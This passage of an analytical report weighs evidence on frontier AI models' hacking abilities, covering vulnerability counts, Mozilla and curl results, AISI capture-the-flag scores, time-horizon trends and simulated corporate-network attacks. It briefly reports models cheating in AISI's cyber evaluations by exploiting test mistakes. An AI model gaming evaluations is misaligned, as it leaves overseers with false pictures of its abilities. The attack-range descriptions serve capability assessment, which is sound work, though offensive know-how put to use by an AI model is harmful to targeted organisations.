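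Reviewers confirmed the model's severity ratings less often than they confirmed that the flaws were real. They assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, and judged 62% to be both real and that serious. They moved almost a third of the real ones down to medium or low. Agreement had been clearly higher in April, at 89%, and Anthropic had used that figure to support its estimate of thousands of serious flaws. The first 198 reports may have been unusually clear cases. Applying the newer rate to all 6,202 findings that the model rated high or critical gives nearly 3,900 serious flaws, a figure Anthropic also offered. This assumes that the unreviewed findings are as likely to be real and serious as the reviewed ones.

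Of the 1,596 reports sent to maintainers, 1,129 went directly to maintainers who had asked for findings without waiting for review. Some of these may have been false alarms, so the number reported should not be read as a portion of the number confirmed. The other 467 went through the outside firms. Most of the flaws that reviewers had confirmed were still unreported.

Anthropic published no count of exploitable flaws. A confirmed flaw is one that a reviewer has reproduced and considers real, but attackers may rarely be able to reach the code that contains it. The confirmed total also includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

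By that measure, the results in May were small. Anthropic pointed out that the 90-day period had only recently begun and that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. It also acknowledged that its reports were adding to the load on maintainers who were already struggling, and that some had asked it to slow down. By November, maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws, up from 6%, so the backlog had lasted beyond the first few weeks.

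Some of the later entries needed correcting. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explained that three of the company's totals fell between October and November, mainly because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates of others. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, examined the public entries and found several where the patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report. In such cases the maintainer or another researcher may have found the flaw first, as AISLE did with one in OpenSSL.

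In an update on 22 May, Anthropic gave a still larger number. It said that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, including flaws in the partners' own products. The partners did not publish a common breakdown of how many they had confirmed or fixed. However, the internet company Cloudflare reported 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were high or critical, and considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

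On 15 May, the only public information available to officials was April's figure of "thousands" of flaws, the 198 reviewed reports, the exploit tests, and statements from the maintainers of individual programs.

### What Mozilla and curl found

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published in April, gave the strongest support. It announced that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's own engineers accepted and repaired these flaws, so the evidence does not depend on Anthropic's judgement. Mozilla rated 180 of the flaws high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

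In 2025, Mozilla typically fixed 20 to 30 Firefox security bugs a month. The figure rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, and to 423 in April. Mythos Preview found the bugs behind 271 of April's fixes in one release and about 37 in others. The rest came from other AI models, older methods such as fuzzing, and outside reporters. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

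Anthropic compared the 271 flaws with the 22 that Opus 4.6 had found for Firefox 148 and called it a more than tenfold increase. Mozilla attributed the increase to both better models and much better techniques for using them. Between the two releases, it had built its own harness, tuned the instructions, and learned to run many searches at once. Before switching to Mythos Preview, Mozilla had already found an impressive number of flaws by running Opus 4.6 in this system. Nobody has published a test of both models in the same Mozilla harness, so it is unclear how much of the increase each factor explains.

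Mozilla gives a flaw a high rating based on warning signs, such as a certain type of memory error, and generally does not try to build an exploit, so a high rating does not mean that an attacker could use the flaw. According to Mozilla, one such flaw is usually not enough to compromise Firefox, because an attacker must also break out of the sandbox and get past protections in the operating system. Mozilla's logs showed the model repeatedly trying one route out of the sandbox and failing, because engineers had redesigned that part of the browser after human researchers used the same route.

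Mozilla wrote that Mythos Preview was "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers. In this account, the model found far more flaws than those researchers, but Mozilla had not seen it find any that an elite human could not have found.

The results for curl were very different. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a Mythos analysis of about 178,000 lines of code on 6 May and described it five days later in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). The analysis listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. The analysis also described about 20 other bugs, with very few mistakes.

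Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos had been "primarily marketing", because he saw no evidence that it was much better than other AI tools. He did think that AI was now far better than traditional analysers at finding security flaws, and other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Those fixes had removed the easier bugs before Mythos scanned the code, which put it at a disadvantage in the comparison. Stenberg's promised access to the model never came through, so someone else ran a single scan for him.

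That scan did not find every flaw in curl. On 26 June, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*, reported that the latest curl release had fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record. AISLE says it found six curl flaws in the wave of research that followed Stenberg's post. Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that the October release would fix another 22, including one of high severity. Some of these may be in code written after the May scan, but most probably are not, because the project is almost thirty years old. The one-flaw result is therefore better evidence of the limits of a single scan with Mythos than of curl being nearly free of flaws.

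Curl also provides a check on what Anthropic means by a real finding. In November, an Anthropic scanning service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reported that the team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and considered another 36 to be ordinary bugs. The scanner had therefore found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), close to the confirmation rates on Anthropic's dashboard, but the maintainers considered only 11% of the reports to be security flaws. That figure may not apply elsewhere, because curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability and Anthropic did not say which model it used. Still, the results show that a finding can be correct but of little use to an attacker.

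Even minor findings take time to deal with. By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, 2026, *curl up 2026 summary*). Most were detailed and high quality, so the team could not ignore them. In July, the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month to recover.

### Whether smaller models could do the same

Other researchers questioned whether finding these flaws required a model like Mythos Preview. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE gave a range of models the relevant pieces of code from Anthropic's public examples. All eight models it tried on the FreeBSD flaw detected the flaw, including a small one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Another small open model worked out the central steps of the OpenBSD flaw.

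AISLE tested whether a model can recognise a flaw when somebody has already picked out the right code, whereas Mythos Preview had to find the code first. Commenters on the online forum post *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* raised this objection and another about false alarms. One noted that AISLE's models spotted the real flaw in 18 of 18 tries but also raised a false alarm in 12 of 18. At that rate, scanning 1,000 harmless pieces of code would produce about 670 false alarms, and someone would have to check them all to find the one real flaw.

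AISLE responded with a second experiment, described in *System Over Model*. It built a tool that scans a whole codebase without anyone selecting the code in advance. In repeated tests with small models, the tool found the FreeBSD flaw, along with new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar then ran the tool on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first. A second run found it, but the tool had buried it among false positives. AISLE had dealt with the objection about selecting the code, but the objection about false positives still applied, at least to the cheapest models.

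Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports a test of two stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, with an openly available coding agent that split files into sections and searched each one. The models reproduced the flaws in FreeBSD, OpenBSD and the encryption library Botan, but only partly succeeded with FFmpeg and wolfSSL, another encryption library. Vidoc concluded that the main abilities were already public and that the hard part was making them work reliably. However, its researchers tested patched cases, so they knew that each project contained a flaw worth finding.

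Both companies have an interest in the argument, since they sell security services that do not depend on Mythos. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, also compares AISLE's public record with Anthropic's. By his count, each company received credit for three FreeBSD vulnerabilities in the same release cycle, and AISLE led by five to one in an OpenSSL release. Maintainers accepted these findings, which makes them better evidence than a replication. But they cover only two projects, chosen by Fort, and do not show how much effort either company put in.

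Anthropic conceded part of the critics' case from the start. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, found high- and critical-severity flaws almost everywhere they looked. In May, Anthropic repeated that many public models could find large numbers of flaws, but said these models could not find the most sophisticated ones or exploit flaws as effectively as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, an outside review of the dispute, also treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate questions.

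Small models could recognise the FreeBSD flaw, and an independent security company got Opus 4.6 to exploit it with human guidance. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote a working exploit with no help after the first request. A bank could therefore expect attackers without access to Mythos to be able to search its software for flaws, but in May those attackers would probably still have needed some expertise to turn the harder ones into attacks.

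## AISI's tests of single hacking skills and the pace of progress

The number of flaws models find in real software is a poor way to compare them, because Anthropic, Mozilla and AISLE used different tools, budgets and targets. AISI gives every model the same problems under the same limits, and uses narrow cyber tasks to estimate how fast AI is getting better at hacking.

### What a model has to do

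Many of the narrow tasks are capture-the-flag challenges. AISI hides a short string of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model must exploit the weakness to reach it. The target might be a program, supplied without its source code, that reveals the flag only when given the right password. A model could translate the program's machine instructions back into something readable (reverse engineering), work out how the program checks the password, and calculate one that passes. The model succeeds if it submits the right string, which a computer can check, but it scores nothing if it completes every step except the last.

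The suite had 95 tasks when AISI tested GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tasks cover reverse engineering, attacks on websites, cryptography, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. AISI built the harder ones with two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. The Decoder reports that these harder tasks include writing exploits for several kinds of memory flaw and unpacking disguised malware.

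AISI's four difficulty levels reflect the experience a person would need to solve a task. AISI's glossary defines a technical non-expert as someone, such as a data analyst, who has technical skills but little or no security knowledge. An apprentice has worked in security for one to three years, a practitioner for three to ten, and an expert for more than ten. The levels are not scores that people with that experience achieved, and AISI's April post on Mythos Preview compares models only with one another.

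Each model works through a scaffold, AISI's term for a harness, and fails the attempt if it runs out of tokens before finding the flag. AISI gave recent models five attempts at every task, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two lower levels and 50 million on the practitioner and expert levels.

For the GPT-5.5 tests, OpenAI supplied both the launch version and a version that refused fewer hacking requests. The scores therefore reflect what the model can do, but an ordinary customer might get less help from it.

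### Scores on the expert tasks

The easier tasks no longer distinguish between the leading models. In late 2023 the best models succeeded on fewer than 9% of apprentice-level attempts, but all the leading models have fully solved the basic tasks since at least February 2026. GPT-5.5 also succeeded on 99% of practitioner-level attempts, according to a chart that The Decoder reproduced. Only the expert tasks were still hard, and no model had completed one before April 2025.

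The first column of figures below comes from AISI's published results, as Digital Watch reported them. The other two come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which gives AISI's pre-release results with margins of error.

| Model | Average success, AISI's results | Average success, OpenAI's system card | Tasks solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 66.7% ± 15.9 | 90.5% ± 12.9 |
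| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | not given | not given |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 52.4% ± 19.2 | 71.4% ± 19.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | not given | not given |

The margins are wide because there are few expert tasks. These percentages are all consistent with 21 tasks attempted five times each, which would mean GPT-5.5 succeeded in 75 of 105 attempts and Mythos Preview in 72.

The margin in OpenAI's card also fits a model that solved 19 of 21 tasks at least once. AISI normally calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the tasks' success rates by the square root of the number of tasks. For 19 of 21, this gives 6.6 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96, the usual factor for a 95% interval, gives 12.9 points, exactly the margin in the card. The margins for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 are probably between 15 and 20 points, since they faced the same kind of test. To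 narrow these margins much, AISI would need to add tasks rather than run more attempts at the same ones.

The gap of three attempts between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is therefore too small to show which model is better, and AISI treats it as within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.4 by 20 attempts, but their intervals still overlap. Both models presumably faced the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might show whether GPT-5.5 is better, but the averages alone are not enough to make one.

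The scores also changed between reports. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest average in OpenAI's card, at 66.7%. In AISI's later results it had the highest, at 71.4%, a difference of about five attempts.

Mythos Preview's reported success rate on expert tasks fell from 73% in AISI's April post to 68.6% in the results published with GPT-5.5. Neither Digital Watch nor The Decoder explains the drop, and AISI does not mention it in its 13 May post on the pace of progress. AISI may have rerun the tasks, changed some of them or tested another version of the model. It received a newer version of Mythos Preview after the April post, but that version was stronger, so the upgrade alone would not explain a lower score. If the 73% also came from 105 attempts, the drop is about five fewer successes and could easily be chance.

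Other testers found a similar level of skill, with some gaps. OpenAI reports that on Irregular's challenges, which each test one skill, GPT-5.5 succeeded 92% of the time at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but 54% of the time at evading detection. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI's counterpart, found that GPT-5.5 beat earlier OpenAI models on capture-the-flag challenges. However, when its specialists probed the model directly, they saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex, which was then about two months old.

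In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that reaches a flag through a mistake in the test may not have used the skill the task was meant to measure. It is unclear how much this cheating affected the spring scores.

Even if the scores are right, they do not show how much a model helps someone who isn't an expert. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, by the American research organisation RAND, has some evidence on this. RAND gave volunteers eight hours to attempt hacking challenges with chatbots based on the leading models of August 2025. Most of the novices could not solve the harder challenges, and even technically trained people found them very difficult. RAND now finds that people without security expertise can solve all of them by using an AI agent, which runs the commands itself instead of giving advice. RAND also cautions that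 tests of attack alone leave out whatever AI does for defenders, and this applies equally to AISI's narrow tasks.

### What a larger token budget buys

A model's score depends a lot on how many tokens AISI lets it use. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment AISI ran with Irregular on models released up to November 2025. Older models soon stopped benefiting from extra tokens because they lost track of what they had tried or could not recover from a mistake. Newer models kept improving up to 50 million tokens, and they solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million.

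AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens raises the rate about as much as going from one to two million, but takes 25 times as many extra tokens. For hard tasks, a small further improvement can take a very large number of extra tokens.

An attempt with the 50-million limit still cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. This is probably AISI's most direct public evidence for the authorities' claim about cost, and it was available before their statement. But failed attempts cost money too, so if a model succeeds in two of five $10 attempts, each success costs $25. The models in the experiment also predate Mythos Preview, which was much more expensive to use.

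Models also perform better with a better scaffold, meaning the instructions and tools they are given. In an earlier experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold, and the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens an unoptimised one needed. AISI runs most models with a simple scaffold, so an attacker who put similar work into a scaffold might get more out of them than the scores suggest.

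### How AISI calculates a time horizon

A success rate is hard to compare over the years, because AISI keeps adding harder tasks as models solve the easy ones. A cyber time horizon avoids this by putting all tasks on one scale, the time a human expert would need. AISI adapted the method from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models and first applied it to software engineering. There are four steps:

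1. AISI gives every task a length. For over a third of the tasks it timed human experts, and for the rest it relied on experts' estimates.
2. It runs a model on all the tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and records how often the model succeeds on each.
3. It fits a curve to the results, with success generally falling as tasks get longer. The length at which the curve crosses 80% is the model's time horizon.
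4. It repeats this for the models that were the best of their time, plots their horizons against their release dates, and fits exponential growth.

A simple version of the curve in the third step is

p(L) = 1 / (1 + (L / L₅₀)^k)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length L, L₅₀ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k is how steeply success falls. Setting p to 0.8 gives a horizon of L₅₀ × 0.25^(1/k). If k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model that solves two-hour tasks half the time would reliably solve only half-hour tasks. Many other researchers report 50% horizons, and their figures look longer partly for this reason.

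The growth in the fourth step follows the formula

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months that have passed, and d is the doubling time. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/d). A doubling time of eight months gives growth of 2.8 times a year, 4.7 months gives 5.9 times, and four months gives eight times.

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. In a year, that would grow to 45 minutes at the slowest of those three rates, 94 minutes at the middle one and a little over two hours at the fastest. At the middle rate, which doubles the horizon every 4.7 months, it would take about 5.5 doublings, or 26 months, to reach 12 hours, the length of the longest task in the suite. That would be late 2027, but by spring 2026 Mythos Preview had solved all six tasks longer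 than eight hours on every attempt.

This comparison is only illustrative. A 12-hour horizon means succeeding 80% of the time on 12-hour tasks in general, and a perfect record on six tasks is not enough to establish that. Sonnet 4.5 may also have been below the trend line, since AISI fitted the line to the best models of each period. If the two results were points on one curve, the horizon would have doubled about every five weeks, which AISI has not claimed.

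A time horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long they take a model. A model may take far less time on a 12-hour task than a person would, and one model solved an AISI reverse-engineering task in about ten minutes. A model with a 12-hour horizon also can't necessarily do everything an expert does in 12 hours, because models fail at some tasks that people finish quickly and solve others easily that people find hard.

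### How the doubling time fell

AISI first published an estimate in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, though it dates the estimate to November. AISI wrote that the length of hacking tasks a model could complete in half of attempts had risen from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It put the doubling time at roughly eight months and called this an upper bound, meaning that progress was at least that fast.

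By February 2026 AISI had an internal estimate of 4.7 months for growth since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models are trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. AISI described the change from eight months as an acceleration. Some of the change comes from the later starting point, because the earlier estimate included the slower progress of 2023 and most of 2024. The success threshold does not explain the change, since AISI's November figure was eight months at both 50% and 80%.

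In their open letter of 15 April, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis told business leaders that the doubling time was four months. AISI's post of 13 May does not explain how they arrived at this figure. AISI's February estimate rounds to five months, the figure reported in CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI just broke every benchmark for autonomous cyber capability*. The ministers may have had a newer estimate that included Mythos Preview, which AISI had just tested. Over a year, the ministers' figure implies a horizon more than a third longer than AISI's February estimate does.

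On 13 May, two days before the joint statement, AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both far exceeded the 4.7-month doubling trend. It did not give a new doubling time. The two models were released within weeks of each other, and AISI wrote that it could not yet tell whether they were the start of faster growth or a single jump.

The financial authorities could have drawn on all of these figures. The doubling times show how quickly the models were improving, and that pace is a good reason for banks to prepare early. But they don't establish the authorities' claim that the models had already surpassed a skilled practitioner, because a model can improve eightfold in a year and still be worse than a skilled practitioner at the end of it.

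### What limits the estimates

AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, which is very few for estimating horizons at the top of the range. If AISI's next six happened to suit models less well, the estimated horizons of the best models could fall sharply. AISI also has only a few human timings for the current six, so their lengths depend heavily on experts' estimates.

Errors in the human timings affect the horizon and the doubling time differently. If the experts overestimated every task by half, all the horizons would be too long by the same proportion, but the doubling time would not change. If they overestimated only the long tasks, newer models' horizons would be overstated more than older ones', and progress would look faster than it was. The second kind of error is harder to rule out because AISI has the fewest timings for the longest tasks.

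The suite was also nearly too easy for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. To find the task length at which a model's success falls to 80%, AISI needs tasks that the model often fails. Mythos Preview failed none of the six longest tasks. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. Either model could become unreliable on tasks slightly longer than 12 hours or only on much longer ones, and the suite has no tasks that would show which. The upper ends of AISI's ranges for both models are therefore very high.

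AISI kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens partly to postpone this problem. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate horizons. The limit also keeps new results comparable with old ones, which AISI obtained under the same limit, but it understates what the newer models can do.

AISI measured that effect in the summer. Its *More compute, more capability* explains that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in line with the time a person needs. A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. A fixed budget therefore runs out first on the longest tasks, and a failure there may mean only that the model needed more tokens. AISI estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened frontier models' horizon from about two hours to 14.

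The trend for models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If the doubling time on the small budget were still 4.7 months, it would be about three months on the large one. AISI concluded that the doubling time depends partly on the budget the tester chooses and is not a fixed property of AI progress.

These newer figures also have problems. Fourteen hours is longer than any task AISI had in May, so the estimate probably extrapolates beyond the data. The two-hour figure is hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's perfect record on the six longest tasks under the same limit. A model could solve a few long tasks and still fail enough shorter ones to have a short horizon, but AISI does not say whether that happened. It did find that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so progress is less even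 than a smooth curve suggests.

AISI recalculated the February estimate of the doubling time with each model left out in turn, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. No single model was responsible for the trend, but this check would not reveal errors in the tasks or timings that all the models shared.

### What other researchers measured

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, July 2025) applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks that take humans from half a second to 25 hours. It found that the length of tasks models could complete doubled about every five months. The best models could solve six-minute tasks half the time, while AISI's figure for the same period and success rate was over an hour.

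Most of that gap probably comes from the human timings. Peters had relied mainly on hacking competitions, using the fastest team's time for each problem. A winning team needs much less time than a typical expert working alone, so every task looked short. When a reader raised this, Peters agreed that it could be a significant reason the horizons came out so low.

The work led to Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit that Peters described in a grant update, *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. Lyptus ran a larger study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study found the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The horizon grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for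 Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. That is about 8.5 doublings in seven years, which agrees with the 9.8-month rate.

Lyptus also found that GPT-5.3-Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million. The researchers took this as a sign that they were still underestimating the rate of progress. AISI reached a similar conclusion several months later.

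METR's tests cover software engineering, a broader field that requires many of the same skills as hacking. Using METR's data, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 at an 80% success rate, or four months with Mythos Preview included. The table compares the main estimates.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AISI, November 2025 | From early 2023 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
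| AISI, February 2026 | From late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Kendall and Jarvis, April 2026 | Not known | 4 months | 8 times |
| Peters, July 2025 | About five years | 5 months | 5.3 times |
| Lyptus | From 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus | From 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's software tasks, as AISI calculated | From late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The estimates that start in 2024 agree fairly well on a doubling time of four to six months, even though the groups used different tasks and human timings. But the estimates are not fully independent, because all three groups used METR's method and tested many of the same models. If the time a task takes a human is a misleading measure of its difficulty for an AI, all of the estimates share that flaw. Still, a doubling time measured in years would be very hard to reconcile with any of these results.

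In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen sets of hacking tests into a single index that does not depend on human timings. It then fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. These results support AISI's finding that both models beat the trend, but they are not fully independent evidence because the index includes AISI's tests.

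Epoch's index and AISI's expert scores differ on whether Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 was better. Both models scored close to the maximum on several of the tests first used to compare them, which hid the difference between them. Some results also came from an early version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5. On newer and harder tests of exploit writing, the version Anthropic gave to its Glasswing partners was well ahead of GPT-5.5.

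## AISI's simulated network attacks

To steal a company's customer records, an attacker must use many of the skills that AISI's narrow tasks test separately, in the right order and on unfamiliar machines. AISI tests this ability on simulated networks called cyber ranges. No model had completed one of these ranges before April 2026. By 13 May, two days before the joint statement, one model had completed both of the ranges AISI was then reporting on.

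### Why a chain of steps is harder than a single task

AISI first adapted public capture-the-flag challenges and later built its own networks. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Ghanem (2025) explained that the public challenges were unrealistic and too simple, and represented real defenders' monitoring poorly.

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model is given a system that is guaranteed to have a weakness. On a network of 20 machines, it has to choose where to look, and many of its attempts will fail. A password from the third machine may be useful only on the twelfth, so the model has to keep track of what it has collected over a long task. It also has to work out for itself when an approach has failed.

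Attacking a network takes more than reading code well. The security company XBOW tested Mythos Preview with a team of ten experts, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* summarises the results. XBOW found that the model was best at analysing source code. But many vulnerabilities appear only in how a system is configured, or in how parts that are secure on their own work together. Even when the flaw was purely in the code, the model did worse without access to the running system than without the source code. The hundreds of flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox are therefore only indirect evidence that it could move through a company's network.

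The chance of making a mistake grows with the number of steps in an attack, so two models with similar scores on single tasks can get quite different results on a cyber range.

### The two ranges

AISI calls its simulated corporate attack "The Last Ones". The network has about 20 machines in four subnets, which are sections partly closed off from one another. The model begins with a connection to the network but no passwords. It has to explore, find weaknesses, steal login details, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and marks nine milestones, from first exploration to control of the whole network.

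AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack. Its paper on the two ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, gave 14 hours, and AISI has used the higher figure in later posts without explaining the change. The human time used for comparison is therefore uncertain by several hours.

The steps also differ a lot in length. The best run by any model in the paper reached step 22 of 32, which AISI equated to roughly six of the 14 hours an expert would need. By that estimate, the first 22 steps take an expert an average of about 16 minutes each, and the last ten about 48 minutes.

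The second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Such systems are a form of operational technology, meaning computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. The model has to get through ordinary office computers first, so if it fails there, its ability to attack the industrial equipment isn't tested.

The Last Ones, where the target is a database, is more like a bank's network than Cooling Tower is. Cooling Tower still helps to check whether a model's success depends on one particular network.

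### Results from April to mid-May

AISI published range results for three versions of the leading models in about a month. The table's last column gives the 95% interval for each model's true completion rate on The Last Ones, calculated from the number of attempts.

| Published | Model | The Last Ones | Average steps, out of 32 | Cooling Tower | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | not completed | 0–28% |
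| April | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 22 | not completed | 11–60% |
| End of April | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | about 22 | not completed | 6–51% |
| 13 May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not given | not completed | 11–60% |
| 13 May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not given | 3 of 10 | 31–83% |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. Its average of 22 steps equalled the best single run in AISI's earlier paper, which covered seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. However, the three completed runs raise that average considerably. They account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps across all ten runs. The other seven usually ended well before the final step, and must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6.

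GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the range, with two successes in the results published at the end of April. AISI's post of 13 May reports three successes in ten runs and doesn't mention the earlier figure. AISI may have repeated the test or used another version of the model. The Decoder describes a curve for "GPT-5.5-Cyber" in the accompanying chart, which would fit the use of another version, but in the text AISI refers only to GPT-5.5. The difference is one run and has little effect on the comparison with Mythos Preview.

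Both models initially failed on Cooling Tower, but AISI found that each had got stuck on the office computers, so the failures were weak evidence that the models were bad at attacking industrial equipment. The models in AISI's earlier paper had done much worse on Cooling Tower than on the corporate range. The most recent of them completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps and never more than three.

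AISI then received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also gave this checkpoint to its partners. AISI concluded that a large jump in ability does not always come with a new model release.

### What ten attempts can establish

The sample is small, at ten attempts, because each one is a long simulated attack. A single success is enough to show that a model can complete a range, but ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often it will.

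If a model succeeds in a share p of n attempts, a common way to find the 95% interval for its true success rate (the Wilson method) is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. For three successes in ten, p is 0.3 and n is 10, which gives a range of about 11% to 60%. The true rate could plausibly be as low as one attack in nine or as high as three in five.

The intervals for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 therefore overlap, even though Opus 4.6 never completed a run. If the two models were equally good and completed three of 20 runs between them, Mythos Preview would account for all three about one time in ten. The completions are therefore only weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better. The six-step gap between the models' averages adds to that evidence because the averages include partial progress from every run.

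The improvement from three completions to six between versions of Mythos Preview is even less certain. If two equally good versions completed nine of 20 runs between them, the newer one would lead by at least this much about 18% of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely.

Uncertainty about the exact rate matters less to an attacker who can try again. If a model succeeds in a share p of its attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

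1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success, and nine give about 96%. For five attempts, that chance would be about 44% at the bottom of the interval (11% per attempt) and 99% at the top (60%).

AISI resets its range after a failed run, so every attempt starts from the same conditions. A bank's staff might notice the first attempt, change the stolen passwords and fix the weakness. A second attempt would then be less likely to succeed, so the two would not be independent. The same obstacle might also stop every attempt, however many times the attacker tried. The 83% figure applies better to an attacker who tries five equally weak companies and only needs to get into one of them.

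### How performance rose with the token budget

Token budgets also affect results on the ranges. Each run on The Last Ones could use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit AISI set for its time horizons.

In its paper on the ranges, AISI reported the same pattern as on the narrow tasks. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount of progress, and raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. AISI did not see the gains level off. An attacker could obtain them by paying for more tokens, which takes no particular technical skill.

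Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million, a gain of about six steps, or a little under two for each doubling of the token budget. If that rate held, Opus 4.6 would need several hundred times 100 million tokens to average all 32 steps. Nobody has tested whether it would hold, and it might well not, because the last steps are much longer than the early ones.

Using a better model was a more practical way to finish the attack than using many more tokens. With the same 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview averaged six more steps than Opus 4.6, about as many as Opus 4.6 had gained from a tenfold increase in tokens. Newer models also got further with only 10 million tokens, where the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

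AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit and expected it to do better with more tokens. The published completion rates may therefore understate what the model could do for an attacker with more time and money. AISI has less data on older models at large token budgets. It ran GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 only up to 10 million tokens, and several later models only five times at the full 100 million.

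Extra tokens help some models more than others. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. A company that tested GLM-5.2 only on the early steps of an attack could easily have concluded that it was as good as Opus 4.6.

### What the ranges left out

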